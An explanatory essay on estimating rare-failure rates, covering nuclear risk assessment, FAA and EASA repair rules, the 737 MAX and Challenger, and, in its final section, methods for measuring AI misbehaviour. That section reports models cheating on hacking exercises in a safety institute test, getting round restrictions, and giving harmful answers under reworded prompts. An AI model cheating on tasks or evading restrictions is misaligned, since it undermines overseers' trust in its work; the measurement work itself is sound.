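In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Nuclear regulators rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of parts into an accident rate for a whole plant. Before the accident, people often quoted a rate of one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The French manufacturer Areva claimed one core-damage event per 1.6 million reactor-years for a newer design, the EPR.

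*In the Shadow of Tomioka*, by the sociologist Downer (2014), compares Areva's figure with two estimates of how often serious accidents have happened. Ramana estimates one per 3,000 reactor-years, and Taebi and colleagues estimate between one per 1,300 and one per 3,600. The estimated rate depends partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. With about 400 reactors in operation, as in 2011, the figures imply the following.

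| Estimate | Reactor-years per event | Expected time between events worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Areva's claim for the EPR | 1,600,000 | 4,000 years |
| Figure often quoted before 2011 | 100,000 | 250 years |
| Historical rate, Ramana | 3,000 | 7.5 years |
| Historical rate, Taebi and colleagues | 1,300 to 3,600 | 3 to 9 years |

The historical rates are roughly 440 to 1,230 times as high as Areva's estimate. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the accidents happened in other designs. The historical rates are about 28 to 77 times as high as the figure for reactors already in operation, which is the fairer comparison.

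Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, identifies four arguments that kept such a gap from discrediting the calculations. He accepts that each contains some truth, and that people shouldn't drop a theory at the first contrary result. For example, someone who finds that water boils at 98°C is probably using a faulty thermometer.

The first argument, which Downer calls the interpretive defence, is that the assessment didn't fail, because the plant was never supposed to withstand such a large tsunami. The American Nuclear Society suggested that Fukushima could count as a success, given the scale of the disaster. Downer replies that choosing which hazards a plant must withstand is part of assessing its risk. The engineers who built the plant to its specification may be blameless, but the assessment still left out the event that destroyed the plant.

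The relevance defence is that Fukushima's assessment failed but was unlike the others, because the reactors were old or Japanese regulation was unusually weak. Downer points out that the reactors were an American design still in use at 23 plants in the United States, and that regulators had repeatedly reviewed the design with updated methods and declared it safe. Similar assurances had failed before. In 1983, three years before the Chernobyl disaster, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl.

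The compliance defence attributes an accident to people breaking rules that the calculation assumed they would follow. Investigators found serious misconduct at Fukushima. But Downer says that people break rules in every large organisation, and that written rules can't cover every situation, so even careful operators have to improvise. Ignoring this in an assessment is a mistake comparable to getting the frequency of earthquakes wrong. The effect might be negligible for a machine that fails once a year, but it can dominate an estimate of one failure in 100,000 years.

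Finally, the redemption defence is to admit the error and say that experts have corrected it. Downer doubts that they corrected as much as they promised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to adopt the changes that came out of its Fukushima review. Downer also argues that finding one error doesn't show how many remain, and asks how many more accidents it would take before anyone could be confident in the figures.

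This last objection is weaker than the others. No correction can show that an assessment is free of errors, but a regulator can decide that a plant is safe enough without such proof. Downer also thinks it is useless to quote a one-in-a-million risk alongside an unknowable chance that the figure is completely wrong. But Ord and colleagues' formula can combine the two, and the resulting risk might still be acceptable.

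### The case for setting old accidents aside

Defenders of nuclear risk assessment have a good argument that the historical accident rate is the wrong one for new plants. Reactors differ from one another far more than airliners of one type do, including in their cooling systems, controls and sites. A flaw in one design may not exist in another, so the average rate across all reactors may be wrong for any particular one.

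The industry also changes its plants after accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, report examples from the nuclear executive Jukka Laaksonen, although they draw a different conclusion. After operators lost control of an early experimental reactor in Idaho, designers had to ensure that a rise in power slows the nuclear reaction. The Windscale fire of 1957 encouraged them to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After Three Mile Island, plants acquired full simulators of their own control rooms, and since Fukushima designers have worked on cooling reactors for long periods without mains or generator power. If each accident leads to changes that remove its cause, a count that treats all the old accidents as still possible will overstate future risk.

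Specialists add that many assessments cover only faults that begin inside a plant during normal operation. They exclude tsunamis, so an estimate may be correct for the events it covers even if a tsunami causes a meltdown. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not justify quoting the result as the total risk of a meltdown.

Part of the record supports the defenders. Wheatley and colleagues compiled data on 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that the rate per operating reactor of accidents costing at least $20 million had fallen since the 1970s. The rate dropped significantly after Chernobyl, but they found no statistically significant decline after that. They estimated the 2015 rate at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. Most of these accidents were far less serious than a meltdown, so this rate isn't comparable with the core-damage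 figures in the table.

Median damage per accident was also about 3.5 times smaller after Three Mile Island than before. But the most expensive accidents account for most of the total cost in the data, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60%. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years, and as costly as Fukushima within 50. The Three Mile Island estimate implies one such accident every 14 years on average, or about one per 5,800 reactor-years with 400 reactors. These forecasts assume that the risks stay much as they were in 2015, and the Fukushima estimate extrapolates from very few large accidents.

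They respond to the argument that the industry keeps learning by noting that insurers find stable patterns in their losses even though drivers and companies also learn from accidents. An earlier paper, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), compared the losses that nuclear safety analyses predict with recorded losses and found that the analyses largely underestimate losses.

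Excluding the old accidents also deprives the defenders of evidence. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that if accidents in other designs are irrelevant to the EPR, so are those designs' accident-free years. Operating evidence for the EPR's safety then starts almost from zero. By the rule of dividing three by the exposure, supporting Areva's figure with 95% confidence would take 4.8 million reactor-years without a core-damage event, or 12,000 years for a fleet of 400 EPRs.

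Until then the figure depends on the analysis, which makes the old accidents relevant again. Even if a new cooling system makes the Fukushima accident impossible in a new plant, experts using similar methods still overlooked a way for a plant to melt down. That is evidence about P(not-A), the chance that such an analysis is wrong. So the defenders can reasonably leave Fukushima out of the accident rate for new reactors, as long as they count it in the error rate for nuclear safety analyses.

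### Why jetliners are easier to know than reactors

Aircraft manufacturers also claim extremely low failure rates based on tests and calculations, and for most types the service record has been consistent with them. Downer calls this a paradox because he thinks tests and models can never be accurate enough to justify such figures. He argues that regulators don't really depend on them. Instead, regulators look at how earlier, very similar aircraft have performed, check that the changes are small, and expect the new aircraft to do about as well.

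This works because airlines fly many nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, so even rare faults eventually show up. Investigators work hard to explain each accident, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to recover wreckage. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows had concentrated stress in the metal, which pressure tests had not revealed. The industry has used rounded windows ever since. Such detailed lessons stay useful only if designs change slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and new composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners, although both would have saved fuel.

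Reactors have these advantages to a lesser degree. They are few, they come in many types and generations, and builders adapt each one to its site. Even if all 400 or so had been running since the beginning of the nuclear age without a single accident, Downer writes, the record would be too short by an order of magnitude to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Sixty accident-free years of 400 reactors would be 24,000 reactor-years, which would rule out only accident rates above about one per 8,000 reactor-years. That would not be nearly enough to confirm a rate of one in 1.6 million, but it would still be useful, so "unknowable" is too strong a word except for claims about the lowest rates.

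Downer cites Concorde as an airliner that broke with tradition. He describes it as an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional jets, but one crash is too few to establish that. The Boeing 787's batteries are better evidence for his view. Most of the aircraft's design drew on long experience, but its makers had little experience with large lithium-ion batteries in airliners, and Boeing's estimate for them was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

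The air traffic failure also fits his account. The 2021 rewrite had changed the flight plan system's design, so part of its five-year record of good service no longer applied, even though it looked like the same system from the outside.

### When it is fair to exclude an incident

Excluding an incident means leaving it out when estimating a future rate, usually on the grounds that its cause is gone or that the case was different. This can be correct. If engineers have removed a software fault from the airliner's displays, it would be wrong to keep expecting the same crash at the old rate. But the cases above show how easily people can misuse this argument, and they suggest four tests.

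Someone has to show what caused the incident, preferably by making it happen again. Fritz Hager reproduced the Therac-25 malfunction, whereas AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch without reproducing it. NATS traced its failure to one flight plan and could explain each step, which is strong evidence. Even so, nobody discovered until June 2024 that the older software would have handled that flight plan.

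The fix also needs checking, both on the original trigger and on similar ones. Waymo's updates fail this test because the violations continued. NATS installed a permanent fix on the night of 18 September 2023. Haigh (2024), then Transport Secretary, told Parliament in *CAA publication of independent report into NATS technical failure* that the panel thought the same circumstances were unlikely to recur. That justifies excluding this combination of waypoints from the estimate, but not every flight plan that might crash the software. According to the CAA review, the regulator would work with NATS to make sure that the system keeps running when other errors occur, including unforeseen ones.

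If a fix has only probably worked, the estimate should exclude only part of the risk from the original fault. Suppose a fault made the displays fail once in 100,000 hours, and tests leave the manufacturer 90% sure that the fault is gone. The expected failure rate from that fault is now one in a million hours.

A third test is whether people would have accepted the excuse before the incident. Suppose Fukushima's operator had announced in 2010 that its risk estimate left out tsunamis higher than the plant's defences. People would have asked how often such tsunamis occur, and the answer would have exposed the problem. Downer notes that a similar tsunami struck the area in 869, and that geological data suggested one about every thousand years. If such a wave would nearly always cause a meltdown, the risk from tsunamis alone was about one in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the figure then in circulation.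 NATS couldn't credibly have excluded duplicate waypoint names in advance either, since it had told the manufacturer to allow for them.

Some exclusions are fair. If the certificate for the displays says the failure rate assumes an inspection every 1,000 flights, the manufacturer can leave out a failure on an aircraft whose airline had skipped inspections for years. The risk to passengers still depends on how often airlines skip them.

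The last test is whether any event could still count against the estimate. Each of Downer's four defences may be right about a particular accident, but together they could explain away almost any accident. Analysts can guard against this by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Areva, for example, could have promised to withdraw its figure if any EPR suffered core damage, from whatever cause, during the first 10,000 reactor-years. If the figure is right, the chance of having to withdraw it would be only about 0.6%.

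## Deciding whether to keep operating after an incident

Suppose investigators trace the dark displays to a software flaw, and the manufacturer raises its estimate of the failure rate from 10⁻⁹ per hour to about 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier calculation. Correcting the estimate doesn't settle whether the aircraft should keep flying while programmers write a fix.

### Expected harm and the cost of stopping

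The simplest approach is to compare the cost of stopping with

expected harm = failure rate × hours until the fix × chance that a failure causes a crash × harm per crash.

Suppose the fleet will fly 100,000 hours before the fix is ready, every failure causes a crash, and each aircraft carries 150 people. At the old rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, there would be 0.0001 expected crashes and 0.015 expected deaths. At the revised rate of 10⁻⁵, there would be one expected crash and 150 expected deaths. If the regulator counts each death as a loss of $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected harm is about $200,000 at the old rate and $2 billion at the new one. If grounding costs $5,000 for every hour not flown, the total is $500 million, which favours flying at the old rate and grounding at the new one.

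But crews may be able to land safely without the displays. If only one failure in 100 causes a crash, the expected harm at the new rate falls to about $20 million, and flying looks reasonable again. The manufacturer could then accept that its estimate was wrong by a factor of 10,000 and still defend a limited period of operation. Its case would depend on the one-in-100 figure, which may have much less evidence behind it than the failure rate.

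This comparison should not be the only test. The expected harm and the cost of stopping both grow with the hours flown, so the result is the same whether the repair takes a week or ten years. With these numbers, the comparison favors flying whenever the chance of a crash is below about 2.6 in a million per hour, which is 2,600 times the certification limit for a catastrophic failure. Passengers also bear most of the risk, while the airline and the manufacturer save most of the money. Regulators therefore limit the risk itself, as well as considering costs.

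The airline usually has options between normal service and grounding the aircraft. If losing the displays is dangerous only in cloud, for example, it could restrict the aircraft to routes with clear weather until the fix arrives.

### How the FAA turns an incident into a risk figure

The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many people a known problem is likely to kill. The figures here come from a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which the agency opened for public comment in 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). An engineer works out how the problem could lead to deaths, then multiplies seven inputs:

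fleet risk = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO.

F is how often the problem occurs per flight hour, U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ is the number of aircraft, and T is the number of days. Their product is the expected number of occurrences. CP is the conditional probability that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome, such as a crash. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the average share of people aboard who die in such an outcome, based on past accidents. EO is the number of occupants exposed, which the FAA normally sets to the aircraft's full capacity. The product of all seven values is the expected number of deaths.

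Individual risk is the chance that a particular person aboard will die, per hour of flight:

individual risk = F × CP × FIR.

Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's risk assessment method after the 737 MAX crashes. That review, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), explains why the FAA needs to measure both total expected deaths and the risk to each person on board. A problem that affects only a few aircraft may be expected to cause few deaths in total but still be unacceptably dangerous for the people who fly on them.

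Suppose 20 aircraft have the faulty displays and each flies ten hours a day. The displays fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, one failure in 100 causes a crash, and a crash kills 80% of the 180 people aboard. Over 25 years, the expected totals are about 18 failures, 0.18 crashes and 26 deaths. The individual risk is 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The FAA compares such results with the following guidelines.

| Measure | Guideline | What the FAA uses it for |
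|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life of the fleet, with no correction | 3 deaths | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Individual risk with no correction | 10⁻⁷ per hour | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until the repair is complete | 3 deaths, or 1 when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Deciding how long the repair may take |
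| Individual risk until the repair is complete | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Considering urgent action |
| Individual risk until the repair is complete | 10⁻⁵ per hour | Keeping the aircraft out of passenger service |

For aircraft with fewer than 150 seats, the guideline is 0.02 "weighted events" instead of three deaths. Weighted events are the expected number of accidents multiplied by the share of occupants who die.

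The displays exceed the fleet guideline but not the individual one. The expected number of deaths would reach three after almost three years of flying. If 400 aircraft had the same displays, the number would reach three in 52 days, although the risk to each passenger would be no higher. The FAA treats these periods as maximums and tells manufacturers to correct unacceptable risks as soon as reasonably practical.

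None of the guidelines requires the FAA to ground an aircraft. Only the head of the agency can do that. The National Academies found no set threshold for the decision and thought there shouldn't be one. In the draft policy that accompanies the handbook, the FAA describes the risk analysis as one of several factors.

The draft handbook also tells engineers to use their best estimates rather than deliberately cautious ones, because exaggerating one risk could divert resources from a larger one. This makes sense when the agency is ranking many problems, but is less reassuring when it is deciding whether to ground an aircraft and one of the inputs is little better than a guess.

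### How long EASA allows for a repair

EASA sets limits mainly by the risk to each aircraft. Its guidance on correcting defects, in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, starts from the overall target behind the certification limits, at most one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours. It reserves a quarter of that risk for defects that people discover in service, and assumes that an aircraft will have ten such defects during a life of 60,000 hours. The allowance for each defect is therefore

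10⁻⁷ × 1/4 × 60,000 ÷ 10 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴,

or about a one in 6,700 chance that the defect will destroy the aircraft before someone repairs it. Dividing this allowance by the hourly risk gives the average time available for the repair.

| Chance of catastrophe from the defect, per hour | Average flying hours until repair | Calendar time at 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 | 15 months |
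| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 3 weeks |
| Above 2 × 10⁻⁶ | None with passengers | Ground the aircraft |

The division would still allow 15 hours of flying at a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour, because such a short period adds little to an aircraft's lifetime risk. EASA rules this out because the few passengers on those flights would face an unacceptable danger. It also limits the expected number of catastrophes across the affected fleet to 0.1 during the repair period, which leaves less time for repairs when a defect affects more than about 670 aircraft.

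EASA's guidance would require grounding the airliner at once if every display failure caused a crash. If one in 100 failures caused a crash, the risk would be 10⁻⁷ per hour and the guidance would allow an average repair time of six months, whether the fleet had 20 aircraft or 400.

EASA recognises a duty to provide the public with air services, so it considers the cost of grounding aircraft. But it does not accept cost as a reason for a significant long-term breach of the safety target. It asks for "reasonably cautious assumptions", whereas the FAA asks for best estimates. It also warns manufacturers not to use the table as an excuse to delay a repair they could easily make sooner.

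### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On this flight the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Good Morning America reported that Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual.

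The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the night before. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew realise they should switch off the motor moving the tail, and they landed safely. Mechanics didn't find the faulty sensor, and the aircraft took off again in the morning.

On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to give pilots instructions for stopping this kind of nose-down movement. Boeing began work on a software fix. On 3 December, the FAA completed a TARAM analysis. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA concluded the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life (about 45 years) of an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which later investigated the crashes, the FAA assumed in its analysis that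 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within seconds.

Fifteen crashes may sound like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft, but the forecast covered decades of flying, mostly by aircraft that Boeing had not yet built. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the estimated rate was

15 ÷ (4,800 × 30 × 3,000) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour.

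EASA's table allows 15 months to correct a slightly higher risk. Under the FAA's guidelines at the time, the forecast clearly required a correction, since it was about 750 times the fleet limit of 0.02 events. But only about 350 MAX aircraft were in service that winter. At the estimated rate, they would have about 0.03 crashes in ten months. With 170 people on each aircraft, expected deaths would take almost six months to reach the FAA's limit of three. If the estimate was right, letting the MAX fly for a few months was consistent with the rules.

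The weak point was the assumption that 99 in 100 crews would recover from the fault once they had the directive. Two crews were known to have faced the fault by then, and one had crashed. Neither crew had known about MCAS, so the directive should have improved the odds, but the FAA had little evidence that it would improve them that much. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. If half of all crews failed to recover, the crash rate would be 50 times as high, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. EASA's formula would then allow about ten days for the repair instead of more than 15 months.

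Comparing the FAA's December estimate with the MAX's record would also have raised doubts. Judging by Boeing's deliveries, the MAX fleet had flown about 140 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. The estimate works out at one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, which predicts about 0.015 crashes in that time, but one had happened. The estimate could still have been right, because the directive was supposed to reduce the risk. But either the directive had made flying much safer, the Lion Air crash had been very bad luck, or the estimate was too low.

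On 10 March 2019, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa and killed all 157 people aboard. The December estimate implied about a one in 100 chance of a crash between the day of the analysis and that date. If half of all crews failed to recover, the expected number of crashes in that period was about 0.5. Exactly one crash was around 30 times as probable under that assumption as under the December estimate.

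China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA said at first that it had found no basis for grounding, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March after satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA already knew of a flaw that could cause such a crash, and a third crash would have done far more harm than a few days on the ground. These considerations outweighed its reason to wait, which was that two crashes of the same type of aircraft can have unrelated causes. The aircraft returned to service only after the FAA published its review of the redesign in November 2020 (FAA, 2020).

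### What the FAA got wrong

Boeing said its own safety process and the FAA's had both supported reminding pilots of an existing procedure and then updating the software. The FAA had treated the directive as a temporary measure, and the forecast of 15 crashes was for the case in which nobody ever made the permanent fix. But Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, conceded at a House hearing in December 2019 that the decision had not achieved the result it needed to.

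The Transportation Department's inspector general partly supported this defence. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA's response to the crashes followed its usual process, which leaves a great deal to engineers' judgement. But this is a weak defence if the process was poor, and AVweb reports that the inspector general also found that the FAA had not updated its guidance on these assessments for more than a decade and lacked quantifiable data on human factors. The FAA agreed to all seven resulting recommendations. An earlier audit had found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

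The National Academies committee found that TARAM had no mechanism for properly assessing how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics would act. It also criticised the FAA for comparing a single best estimate with each limit. If the range of uncertainty around an estimate includes the limit, the committee recommends collecting more data or relying more on other protections, such as backup systems. This advice would have been useful for the MAX, where plausible assumptions about pilots gave repair times from days to more than a year. The committee also found no documented process for independent review. The Columbian reports that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the committee, so the committee's criticisms concern the method in general.

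The FAA's draft handbook now recommends testing how much the result changes when uncertain inputs vary, and specifically mentions human reliability. The limit of one expected death in the table above would also have made a difference, because the MAX fleet would have reached that limit in about two months, several weeks before the second crash, even assuming that 99 in 100 crews would recover.

Better data on pilots may be hard to obtain. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

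### Challenger and the damage NASA learned to accept

Lion Air had one warning from a flight that landed safely, while NASA had several years of such warnings before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, one behind the other.

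The design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings, but NASA found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. By the time of the accident, it had found O-ring damage in this type of joint on seven of the 23 flights whose boosters it had recovered. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, accepted the damage after each flight because the second ring could seal the joint if the first failed, and because rings with deeper cuts than any flight had produced still held the pressure in laboratory tests.

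The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and set out his objections in an appendix to its report. In one case, the erosion had gone a third of the way to the critical depth, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge beam designed not to crack under a certain load. If the beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor at all. The crack shows that the engineers don't understand how the beam behaves, so they can't assume that the next crack will be no deeper.

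Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures closer to one in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not settle the disagreement between the engineers and the managers. A run that long had a 79% chance if the engineers' risk estimate was right and a nearly 100% chance if the managers' was, so it favoured the managers by less than 1.3 to 1. Other evidence favoured the engineers. Feynman noted that about one in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and thought that special care might reduce this to one in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

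On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold would stiffen the O-rings and recommended waiting until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, about 12°C. During the discussion, people compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, and saw no obvious pattern because some had been warm and some cold. They should also have looked at the flights without damage. All four flights with joints below 18°C had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and NASA launched at about 2°C.

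In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the engineers, including some who opposed the launch, had earlier agreed that it was safe to fly with some O-ring erosion. She disputes the view that reckless managers ignored their engineers, because people followed the required procedures and recorded their reasons. Each time they accepted some damage, they used it as the standard for judging the next case, so they gradually came to treat a departure from the design as normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

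Her account is more troubling than one that blames bad managers, because careful people could make the same mistake. It also suggests deciding, before any damage is found, how much would be enough to stop the flights. NASA repeated the pattern with the insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam struck shuttles on many flights without disaster, until a piece damaged Columbia's wing in 2003 and seven more astronauts died.

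### When survival is evidence and when it is luck

A near miss provides evidence about two different things. It shows that a dangerous condition can occur, and perhaps that it is more common than people thought. It also shows that the remaining protection worked at least once. The risk depends on both:

accident risk per use = chance of the dangerous condition × chance that the condition leads to an accident.

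About 30% of shuttle flights had O-ring damage. For the managers' estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of disaster to be right, the chance that damage would lead to disaster had to be below about one in 30,000. Seven safe returns with damaged rings are far too few to show this, because they rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 35%.

Surviving an incident is much better evidence of safety when it has happened many times under the same conditions and people understand why. Twin-engined airliners, for example, have often landed safely after losing an engine. Manufacturers design them to fly on one engine and pilots practise doing so, so each safe landing tests protection that will be there next time. The O-rings, by contrast, had survived only a few times, at higher temperatures, and nobody could fully explain why the damage varied.

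The night before the Lion Air crash, the crew flying the same plane survived partly because a third pilot was in the cockpit. Most flights don't have one, so the incident was weak evidence that an ordinary crew would recover, but strong evidence that the sensor could fail and set off MCAS. Investigators can judge how much luck was involved in a near miss by asking what would have happened if some incidental detail had been different.

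### How nuclear regulators score near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this kind of judgement numerically. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it began a programme to identify accident precursors, which are events or faults at nuclear plants that could have been steps towards a meltdown. Analysts take the plant's risk model, mark the equipment that failed as failed, and calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged.

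Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators, each with a one in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a one in ten chance that operators won't restore power in time. If the generators are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 4 × 10⁻⁵.

If one generator fails during the event, the figure rises to 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500, even if the other generator works and nothing else goes wrong. If the first failed because of bad fuel that both share, the second was also much more likely to fail, so the score should be higher still. The score therefore depends on how much protection was left and how reliable it was, not on how much damage occurred.

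The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the estimated chance that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance is at least one in 1,000. For a lasting fault that causes no event, analysts calculate how much it added to the chance of core damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold back the high-pressure water. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, then agreed to let it run until February 2002. The liner held and nobody was hurt, but the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

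Regulators can also roughly estimate the accident rate, without waiting for a meltdown, by adding up the scores and dividing by the reactor-years of operation. Ten precursors with a score of one in 1,000, spread over 1,000 reactor-years, suggest one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. But the scores come from a risk model, so they can be far too low if the model leaves out a way for the remaining protection to fail. An early NRC study based on precursors from 1969 to 1979 put the rate at roughly one accident per 200 to 600 reactor-years, and the nuclear industry argued that this rate was many times too high.

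Some near misses are clearly serious even if such disputes remain unsettled. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the pilots' response was the last protection against a crash. Even if only one crew in 100 would fail, as the FAA later assumed, that flight's estimated chance of crashing would be one in 100, ten times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor.

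## How rates of AI misbehaviour are estimated

Nuclear regulators have few events to score, but people send language models billions of queries a day. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. Many now work as agents and also run programs, edit files and use websites. Developers measure exposure in runs, responses or conversations instead of flight hours. They publish rates for misbehaviour such as giving dangerous instructions, cheating on a task or getting round a security restriction. One method can produce a rate below 0.01% and another a rate of 20% for the same model.

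### Counting failures in tests

When misbehaviour is common, testers can count how often it happens. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models hacking exercises with rules about how to solve them, and ran each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 runs, or 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the exercises show that GPT-5.4 cheated more often than Mythos Preview, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

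If a test finds no failures, testers can use the rule of three, which gave the exposure needed to support Boeing's battery figure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be zero, but supporting a claim of one in a million would take three million clean tests.

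The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a developer tries 100 prompts 100 times each, the 10,000 runs test only 100 prompts. If none of those prompts causes a failure, up to 3% of the prompts users send could still cause one every time.

Trying each prompt only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Llama also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer samples, but the order reversed at about 1,000 samples per request.

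Researchers used importance sampling to estimate the rate of rare misbehaviour from fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved much more often, then gave each bad answer less weight to correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered model then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. Half the samples are harmful and the rest count as zero, so the average is 0.0001, the original rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, but it requires access to the model's internals.

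The results also showed that the chance of a harmful answer can vary greatly between similar prompts. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording of it. A developer who tested only the original wording and assumed the same rate for the reworded question would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 200,000.

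### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Developers often need to know how a model will behave on far more prompts than they can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the riskiest few prompts in a small sample to estimate the worst case among a large number of prompts.

1. Collect a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts of the kind that people will send after release.
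2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. Testers can do this even if the behaviour has never appeared, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text, including a particular dangerous sentence.
3. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
4. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, suggests that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line.
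5. Fit a line to those ten points, extend it to a share of one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts.

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Here −log p has shrunk by a third, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

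| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Sample |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Sample |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

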